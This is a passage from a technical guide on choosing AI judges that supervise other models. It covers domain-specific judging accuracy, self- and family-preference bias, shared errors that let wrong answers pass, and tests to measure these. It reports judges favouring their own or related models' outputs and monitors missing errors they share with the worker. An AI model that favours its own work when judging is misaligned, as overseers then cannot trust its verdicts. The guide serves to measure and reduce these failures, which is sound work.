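Commit-first judging doesn't seem to be common. Gozel examined 24 default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found it in none. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the worker's answer in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

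### When the supervisor has more to go on

Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single right answer that the judge assesses without outside help. A supervisor with a rubric, a set of tests or a quick check may catch errors in work it could not have done itself, and some tasks are easier to check than to solve.

Giving a judge outside evidence can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), three judges decided whether claims were faithful to a source text. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Without the source, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 on a measure that equals the AUC for yes-or-no verdicts. With the source, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795.

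In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once the judge could read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range. Being able to do the task itself would not have helped the judge without the passages, because finding the error required comparing the answer with them.

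When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct reference summary along with a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a judge that is given one may mark down the others. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

Evidence also has to be relevant to the claim. On the solar-cell questions that Han and colleagues used, the retrieved passages helped Claude Opus 5.5 little, but one worker answered by querying a database, and its queries and their results were more useful. With no evidence, Opus accepted 46.6% of this worker's wrong answers. When it could read the queries and results, it caught mistakes such as calculating a mean when the question asked for a median, and it accepted 26.0%. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

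The answer key also helped a weak judge, Qwen3-14B, but did not make it a good one. Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of all wrong answers without the key and 10.3% with it, compared with 0.1% for Opus. Without the key, it also ranked the worst of the six workers first. That worker had no access to the literature and was right 4.2% of the time.

### Judging skill by domain and type of error

Solving ability is therefore only part of what makes a good judge. Laddha and colleagues gave small judges the correct answers, and some were still far worse at judging general reasoning than mathematics. The judges' rankings also changed with the kind of verdict. Phi-4 was the best of the 16 at deciding whether an answer was right, but only ninth at scoring the quality of conversations. Phi-4-Reasoning, which shares its base model, was fifth at judging correctness and first at scoring conversations.

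Ren and colleagues asked a Gemini model whether solutions relied on shortcuts. It agreed with expert reviewers on about 77% of the solutions in mathematics and in physics each, but only 62% in chemistry.

Even within one subject, a judge's accuracy can depend on the type of error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven judges pairs of answers, one sound and one with a planted error. The error was an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification that was important. The table shows how often each judge preferred the sound answer in 139 difficult pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

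| Judge | All errors | Invented facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

Five of the seven judges scored well below 50% on omissions, which means that they usually preferred the answer with the omission. A developer who chose Sonnet for its overall score would not expect that. Li and colleagues point out that the two judges with the best omission scores are among the three weakest overall, but one of them, GPT-4o-mini, scored 51.7%, about what guessing would give. The set contained only 30 omission pairs, so each of these scores has a margin of error of about 15 points.

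The gap between two models from the same family can also vary by domain. On another test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 60.7% at judging knowledge questions, but GPT-4o scored 10.8 points higher at judging reasoning. Some apparent gaps disappear on a different test set. Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 11 points on omissions in a set that Li and colleagues had built from the judges' own mistakes, but it had no lead on the 139 pairs in the table, which they chose independently of those mistakes.

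### A test to run before choosing

A developer can test the candidates directly, one domain at a time:

1. **Collect questions with known answers.** They should resemble the worker's real tasks, and the candidates should not have seen them in training.
2. **Have each candidate solve them.** Allow several attempts, count missing answers as wrong, and compare the result with 1/k. A candidate near that level is unsuitable for reference-free judging in that domain, though it may still be usable with a rubric, a source text or tests.
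3. **Have the remaining candidates judge the worker's answers.** Include right and wrong answers to the same questions, and give the candidates exactly the material they will have in use. Record both acceptance rates and the AUC within questions.
4. **Repeat the judging with commit-first.** This works only where two answers can be compared, and it is worth keeping only in the domains where it helps.
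5. **Check the most costly types of error separately.** An average can hide a weakness like the one with omissions.

The judging step matters more, since the solving step mainly saves the cost of testing candidates that have little chance of passing. Solving is cheap to test. Gozel's probe made twelve calls to each judge, which cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

If the worker makes few errors, developers can plant some in its correct answers, but they need to check that the planted errors make those answers wrong. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues reviewed samples of their planted errors, 92.2% of those in technical answers had done so, compared with only 59.4% of those in creative writing.

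Small samples can mislead. If a candidate gets 40% of 50 four-option questions right, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the result barely rules out guessing. With 200 questions, the margin is about 7 points. Measuring the acceptance rates takes similar numbers of right and wrong answers in every domain, and collecting them is likely to be the main expense.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good results in use. In a pilot, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which rewritten instructions a worker should keep. On factual questions, a judge with a within-question AUC of 0.74 accepted no harmful rewrites but rejected 44% of the useful ones. The worker scored 82.5%, compared with 87.5% when rewrites were chosen at random, though the ranges overlapped. In mathematics, a judge with an AUC of 0.43 did worse than random choice, with the worker scoring 23.8% compared with 35.0%. Each condition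 had only two or three runs.

The measured rates remain useful after the choice, because they allow a developer to correct the supervisor's reports. If a supervisor accepts a share A of a worker's answers, then

Worker's accuracy = (A − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

The hypothetical supervisor from the first section accepted 58% of all answers, including 80% of the correct ones and 25% of the incorrect ones. The formula gives (0.58 − 0.25)/(0.80 − 0.25) = 0.60, which is the worker's true accuracy. If a supervisor is only guessing, the two rates are equal and the formula fails because it divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that also uses both rates, with a version for judges whose performance is uneven. When a supervisor's ability varies by domain, the correction has to use separate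 rates for each domain, since rates measured in mathematics would give the wrong accuracy in law.

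## Measuring favouritism toward a model's own or related outputs

A supervisor's acceptance rates can depend on which model wrote the answers as well as on the domain, and one possible reason is favouritism. Researchers call favouritism toward a judge's own outputs self-preference, and favouritism toward the outputs of related models family preference. In both cases the judge rates outputs higher than their quality justifies, so counting how often it prefers its own answers doesn't measure either. A judge that picks its own answer in 80% of comparisons may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 80% of the time.

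### Deserved and undeserved preference

Questions with checkable answers make it easiest to separate favouritism from a justified preference for a better answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, and they were mostly right to. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own, it was right 96.6% of the time.

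Qwen2.5-72B did much worse on its own mistakes, choosing its own answer in 86% of cases where that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Less accurate models tended to do this less often.

Where no program can check the answers, researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with those of outside judges. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three unrelated models. On everyday requests, this verdict favoured Qwen2.5-72B's answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, so it slightly underrated them by this measure. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have suggested that Qwen had a small bias towards its own answers. The combined verdict is only a rough guide to quality, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

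By this measure, larger models were less biased. The excess was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. This seems to contradict the 86%, but the two studies measure different things. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that connects them. Let q be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, r the share of those in which it picks its own, and u the share of the remaining comparisons in which it picks its own anyway. Then

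Excess preference for its own answers = (1 − q) × u − q × (1 − r)

Suppose a strong judge has the better answer 90% of the time, picks it in 97% of those cases, and picks its own answer in 80% of the others. It wrongly picks its own answer in 8% of all cases and wrongly rejects it in 2.7%, so its excess is 5.3 points. A weak judge that has the better answer 40% of the time, picks it in 60% of those cases, and picks its own answer in 50% of the others has an excess of 30 − 16 = 14 points. The strong judge's excess is smaller, even though it picks its own answer more often when that answer is worse, because its answer is worse in far fewer cases.

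### The "narcissism" critique

Even when a judge votes for its own wrong answer, the reason may not be that it wrote it. A judge that could not solve a question may be unable to tell which of the two answers is better, and if it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time.

Roytburg and colleagues control for this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the competing answer the same. If the judge votes for the substitute just as readily, it is not favouring itself. They applied the control to the methods of four earlier studies, with 37,448 queries in all. These are some of the results:

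| Judge | Test | Votes for its own wrong answer | Difference from votes for another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant.

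However, the 89.6% figure probably overstates how much of the bias is explained. When a judge preferred the substitute to its own answer, as GPT-4 did, the calculation counts more than 100% of its bias as explained, which raises the average. Several of the larger models still had an excess of about 20 points, although Qwen's mathematics figure is based on only 20 questions.

The remaining preference may still not be favouritism. The judge's own wrong answer contains a mistake that the judge is prone to make, so it may make the same mistake again when it checks the answer. A substitute answer will often contain a different mistake. Hiding the author's name would not remove a preference that arises this way.

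### Why comparing answers within one judge misleads

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference among four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied both judges and candidate answers, but no judge saw its own answers. For each of 194 requests, one judge from each family compared all six pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

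An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0.5 if it won in only one, and 0 if it lost in both. A judge's support for a family is the average score of that family's answers under that judge. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others doesn't isolate favouritism, because the families' answers may differ in quality. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families 0.460 on average, an apparent bias of 0.160. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, an apparent bias of −0.004. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst, so even an impartial judge would have given Qwen more support than the others and Yi less.

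The corrected test looks at one family's answers and compares the judges:

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for the other families | Apparent bias | Other judges' average support for this family | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
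| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

(Llama's last figure differs slightly from the result of the subtraction because of rounding.) Qwen's bias falls by half, and Yi is as biased as Qwen.

The algebra shows where the quality goes. Write judge j's support for family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is how far family c's support from the whole panel lies above or below average, and γ_jc is the extra support it gets from judge j in particular. The b terms sum to zero over the families, and the γ terms sum to zero over the families for each judge and over the judges for each family. For a family f, the two tests then give:

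- Within one judge: P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other families = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)
- Between judges: P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges = 4/3 × γ_ff

The term b_f cancels in the comparison between judges because it appears on both sides of the subtraction, but it remains in the comparison within one judge, where it raises Qwen's figure by 0.084 and lowers Yi's by 0.080.

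Averaged over the four families, sharing a family with the judge raised support by 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard were smaller than that, though the leaderboard measures win rate, which is a different quantity.

### Quality, predictability and order

The correction controls for quality only as the panel rates it. If Yi's judge detects real merits in Yi's answers that the other judges miss, the method counts this as favouritism. Awuni and colleagues therefore had people compare 400 of the pairs without knowing which models wrote the answers. If same-family judges had been responding to real quality, adding the human verdicts to a statistical model of the judgements should have shrunk the effect of shared family. The coefficient for shared family barely changed, from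 0.370 to 0.382. However, this check is not strong, because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs, and such noisy labels can miss small differences in quality.

One possible cause is familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed that judges favour text they would have been likely to produce themselves. In Awuni and colleagues' data, answers from the judge's own family had a typical perplexity of about 2 under the judge, compared with about 4 for other families' answers, which means the judge gave each token roughly twice the probability. Allowing for this difference reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This reduction doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because shared training could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and closer to what the judge counts as good.

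Answer order was a separate problem, because swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. If a judge picks its favourite answer with probability p each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Gemma's judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have chosen by position rather than wavering at random. Every reversed pair scores 0.5, which hides any family preference in that pair. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the family lift was 21.1 points, but these pairs came disproportionately from the steadier judges, so 21.1 is not a better estimate than 6.7.

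### The same comparison with current models

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it, out of a maximum possible difference of seven places.

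| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Competing answers it ranked below its own | Places gained from its own judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Both Qwen models favoured their own weak answers, while Opus 5 mostly agreed with the other judges that its answers were the best. A simple win rate would miss this difference and make Opus 5 look like the most biased judge and the Qwen models look less biased.

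The ranking measure can't register much favouritism by a model whose answers already rank near the top. The other judges placed Opus 5's answers at about second on average, so Opus 5 could not have gained much more than one place, and it gained 0.97. That figure therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 favours itself less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had much more room to move up.

Raw scores can also hide favouritism. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, probably because it scored every model harshly.

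Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so it shows where judges disagree with each other rather than where they depart from medical quality. Comparing judges also can't detect a bias that they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, against 0.44 for human raters, and notes that neither panels nor reversing the order removes a shared bias. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, so a model that writes long answers may benefit with every judge.

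### Favouritism under a rubric

A rubric breaks a judgement into yes-or-no criteria, which might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met. They then divided this false acceptance rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs of models outside its family. A judge that wrongly passes 3% of the failed criteria in its own outputs and 2% of those in outputs from outside its family has a ratio of 1.5.

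Programs could check the criteria on two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and on LiveCodeBench the judge has to predict whether a program passes each test in a set. People wrote HealthBench's criteria for medical conversations, and the reference for these was a majority vote of five models.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
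|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Every judge's bias varies by task. GPT-5's ratio ranges from about 1.5 to 20, and Llama 4 Maverick was lenient with its own code but strict with its own medical answers. GPT-5's IFEval figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

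GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 is hard to interpret. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts, so its false acceptance rate for other models' code must have been low, and a small denominator can make a ratio very large. Strong programmers also tend to make subtler mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all 12 judges found them to assess, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The grouping accounts for mistakes that are hard for every judge to spot, but not for those that are hard for GPT-5 in particular. A judge that misunderstood a problem when writing the program is likely to misunderstand it again when predicting the test results.

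Using a related model as the judge doesn't avoid favouritism. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 8.95 for programs by the related model GPT-5, higher than its ratio for its own programs.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 favoured its own outputs by about 4.6 points out of 100, after adjusting for its general strictness, and the small Gemma 3 4B favoured its own by nearly 11. The reference vote included a member of every judge's family, which hides some of the bias. When Pombal and colleagues excluded the judge's own family from the vote, the ratio for gpt-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

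They also found that familiarity explained only part of the favouritism. Among the outputs that a judge found most predictable, its own still had a ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. Whether the judge recognised the output mattered more. The ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't.

### Judges with little or negative bias

Human ratings can provide the outside standard, as long as the method allows for some judges being stricter than people. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three people rate each one. They then fitted an equation that, leaving aside a term for each aspect of quality, has this form:

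Judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its relatives' answers

The baseline and slope account for general strictness, so the bonuses measure favouritism. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave their own answers a positive bonus. Two older models, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, gave their own answers almost no bonus. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers a negative bonus, mainly because it marked them down for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

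Awuni and colleagues did find that Llama judges favoured outputs from their own model family, but they used later models and a different task, and their main estimate did not use human ratings. A result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored almost equally. They found that more capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers, and sometimes more so. Some were very good at recognising a clearly better answer but still favoured their own when the answers were close.

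### What an authorship label does

All the judges so far had to infer authorship from the text, if they did so at all. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the text from the label. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models' choices differed in characteristic ways, but because the models wrote nothing themselves, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

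Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

Chae and colleagues then took selections that a judge had scored about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Six judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "another model" label. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

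In the medical study, by contrast, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the real name of the model that had written each answer. Perhaps a model doesn't always connect a product name with itself as it does the words "your own".

The unlabelled test found no self-preference, but this result is hard to generalise to ordinary answers because the test removed the wording and style that judges may be responding to. The label effect is more relevant in practice because some systems reveal authorship by design, for instance when a model revises its own draft or an agent reviews its own actions.

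### Testing a candidate judge for favouritism

The test needs answers to the same questions from several authors, and several judges to compare:

1. Collect answers from the candidate judge, its relatives and at least two unrelated models, and remove all names. If a model has trained on the candidate's outputs, count it as a relative too, since judges can favour such models (an effect called preference leakage).
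2. Have the candidate and judges from other families assess every answer, in both orders if they compare pairs. Leave out judges that can't recognise a clearly better answer. Yang and colleagues required at least 80 correct choices out of 100 easy pairs.
3. Compare the candidate with the outside judges on related answers and on unrelated ones. Ignore any verdict by an outside judge on its own family's answers.
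4. If the correct answers are known, repeat the comparison for wrong answers alone, to get the effect on the false acceptance rate.

The result of the third step is

Favouritism = (candidate − outside judges, on related answers) − (candidate − outside judges, on unrelated answers)

Suppose the candidate accepts 80% of answers from related models and the outside judges accept 70%. On answers from unrelated models, the candidate accepts 66% and the outside judges 60%. The candidate is 10 points more lenient than the judges toward related models and 6 points more lenient toward unrelated ones, so 6 of the 10 points are general leniency and the other 4 are favouritism.

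Measuring favouritism takes more than two judges. The Claude judge and GLM-5.2 disagreed about Opus 4.6 on the healthcare benchmark, and identifying which of them was the outlier would have required more judges from other model families.

These effects are small, so measuring them takes a lot of data. With 200 related and 200 unrelated wrong answers, and false acceptance rates near 25%, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, larger than the average lift that Awuni and colleagues found. With 1,000 of each, it is about 4 points, and using the same questions for both groups may reduce it further.

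Measuring favouritism is most worthwhile when the supervisor will compare workers from different families, because favouritism can change which one it picks. If the supervisor only checks one worker, its acceptance rates on that worker's answers already include any favouritism, so a related judge with better rates than an unrelated one is still the better choice.

### What the remedies can repair

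Hiding authorship takes little effort and removes the effect of labels, but not a preference for the text itself, which was 1.22 places in Ansari and colleagues' unlabelled rankings. Rewriting all the answers in one style can reduce that preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, it cut the excess preference of Llama-3.1-8B's base model from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But a rewrite can change the content, so it suits comparisons of general helpfulness better than checks of a proof or a program, where one altered symbol may matter.

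Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when judges used rubrics than when they chose between two answers directly, but it persisted even where every criterion was objective. In the medical study, self-preference was about the same with a rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26). Yang and colleagues had more success by making judges compare answers on one aspect of quality at a time, which reduced bias by 31.5% on average.

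Giving the judge more time to reason has produced mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that longer reasoning made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in bias on IFEval for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

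A panel of judges from different model families dilutes each judge's favouritism. A majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18, but much of the favouritism remained.

Statistical correction estimates the bonus and subtracts it from the judge's scores, which can repair a ranking. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that the bias they measured was about as large as the 0.02 score difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, enough to decide which came first. The correction assumes that the human ratings are sound and that judges otherwise score answers as people do. If a judge rates long answers higher than people do, and its own answers are short, the two effects can cancel and the estimate will miss the favouritism.

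Subtracting the bonus also corrects only averages. It can lower a model's total by the right amount without showing which of the model's accepted answers are wrong, so it doesn't help a supervisor that has to accept or reject each answer. Because the bonus varies with the task and the model version, a developer has to re-estimate it whenever either changes.

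## Measuring errors that supervisor and worker share

A supervisor that shows no favouritism can still accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. How often this happens depends on the pair of models, so no test of the supervisor alone can measure it.

### How a shared mistake gets past a competent supervisor

The solver model in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, in which a judge accepts answers that match its own, assumes that the judge's mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options. Chen and colleagues also give a version without that assumption:

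AUC = (1 + c − r)/2

As before, c is the judge's competence. The new term, r, is the share of the worker's wrong answers that the judge also gives when it answers the question itself.

Suppose a judge solves 70% of a set of four-option questions. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it repeats 10% of the worker's mistakes, so r is 10% and the AUC is 0.80. If r is 40%, the AUC drops to 0.65, and if r is 70%, it is 0.50, no better than guessing. In all three cases the judge's competence, c, is 70%, well above the threshold of 1/k, which is 25% here. A useful judge therefore also needs c to be greater than r. The rate r can exceed the judge's overall error rate because the questions that the worker gets wrong are often hard for the judge too.

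Chen and colleagues expect r to be highest when the two models share training data and the question has few options, since both may choose the same plausible wrong answer. In free text, unrelated mistakes rarely match, but both models can still give the same wrong answer if they learned the same misconception from shared material.

The formula can be rearranged as r = 1 + c − 2 × AUC to give a rough estimate of r for the two Claude judges on Chen and colleagues' factual questions. Haiku would have repeated about 37% of the worker's mistakes, and Sonnet about 10%. The worker was also a Haiku model. Both estimates are probably too high, because inconsistent scoring also lowers the AUC, but the gap between them is large.

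### A better solver can be a worse supervisor

Suppose a worker answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Two models can check its answers, only one of which is related to the worker.

| | Related model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it solves itself | 70 | 64 |
| Correct answers it accepts, out of 60 | 54 (90%) | 48 (80%) |
| Wrong answers it accepts, out of 40 | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
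| Precision | 73% | 86% |
| Verifier gain | 13 points | 26 points |

If p is the worker's accuracy, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate, the verifier gain (precision minus the worker's accuracy) is

Verifier gain = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) − p

Checking with the related model raises accuracy by 0.54/(0.54 + 0.20) − 0.60 = 0.13, and checking with the unrelated one raises it by 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) − 0.60 = 0.26. The related model adds only half as much accuracy even though it solves more questions.

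If both models judge by comparing their own answers with the worker's, they miss an error whenever they repeat it. Each solves 16 of the 40 questions that the worker gets wrong. On the other 24, the related model repeats the worker's mistake 20 times and makes a different one 4 times, while the unrelated model repeats it 8 times and makes a different one 16 times. The related model solves more questions overall only because it does better on those the worker already gets right, where there is no error to catch.

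When errors are correlated, c in the AUC formula has to be the share of the worker's correct answers that the supervisor reproduces, not the supervisor's overall accuracy. In the example, the related model's share is 90% and its overall accuracy is 70%. With the right values, the AUCs are 0.70 and 0.80.

The unrelated model gives the higher gain, but it also rejects 12 correct answers, while the related one rejects only 6. This matters little if the worker can easily try again, but if a person has to look at every rejected answer, 44 rejections instead of 26 may matter more than the extra precision.

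Lu and colleagues checked whether verifier gain predicts real improvement. They paired 12 models in every combination and let the worker retry until the supervisor accepted an answer, up to ten times. The measured improvement tracked the predicted gain, and more closely with ten attempts than with three. But retrying doesn't help on a question that the worker never gets right.

### Checking its own work, a relative's or a stranger's

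The same study tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions that ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate science and common sense. Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked answers from other models in its family, and largest when it checked answers from another family.

Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own answers. As solving ability rose, models accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those written by models in other families. A developer who looked only at the share of correct verdicts would miss this, because that share generally rose with solving ability.

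Lu and colleagues found the same split when they compared Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers, so the gain from self-checking fell. The gain from checking other model families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

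One reason may be that reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can find, the remaining ones are mostly those it can't, so a second pass by the same model is unlikely to find them.

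This study counts some related models as separate families, though. Its main comparison covers Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, and the DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model. Three of the four "families" are therefore related under the definition used here, as are the models in many of the cross-family pairs. The study probably understates the advantage of an unrelated supervisor as a result.

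Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly, by converting solutions into lists of numbers that represent their content and comparing the lists. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of the worker's wrong answers the supervisor accepted, both within and across model families. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. The measure reflects wording and style as well as mistakes, so it can't separate shared errors from a preference for familiar reasoning.

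### Why mathematics and logic gain more than factual recall

Verifier gains depend on the type of task as well as the pair of models. They were highest on Sudoku, school and competition mathematics, and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. They were lower on common sense, science and social science.

Sudoku and 3SAT are much easier to check than to solve. A supervisor can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, and a 3SAT answer by substituting the values into each clause. It doesn't need to solve the problem itself, so it can catch mistakes that it would have made. Matrix multiplication has no such shortcut, and it wasn't among the tasks with high gains.

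Checking a fact from memory usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it. If supervisor and worker have both learned the wrong date for a treaty, the supervisor has no rule for checking the date. Shared errors are therefore more dangerous in domains that depend on recall, unless the supervisor can consult a source.

### A measure of how alike two models' mistakes are

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. *Great Models Think Alike* corrects for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

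CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option on a question, averaged over all questions. When a model gives a probability for each option, the calculation multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If their accuracies are a and b and each question has m options, then

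Chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1)

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they are both right on 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 16, observed agreement is 0.76, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.50. A CAPA of 0 would mean they agree no more than independent models, and 1 would mean they always agree.

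An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement. Suppose the same two models are still both wrong on 20 questions but never choose the same wrong option. CAPA falls to 0.17, while error consistency stays at 0.52. The difference matters for supervision because a judge that compares answers will reject a mistake that differs from its own.

CAPA differs from r because it also counts questions that both models get right. In the example, agreement is 24 points above chance, and 11 of those points come from shared correct answers. Two models with the same CAPA can therefore differ in how many of each other's mistakes they would accept.

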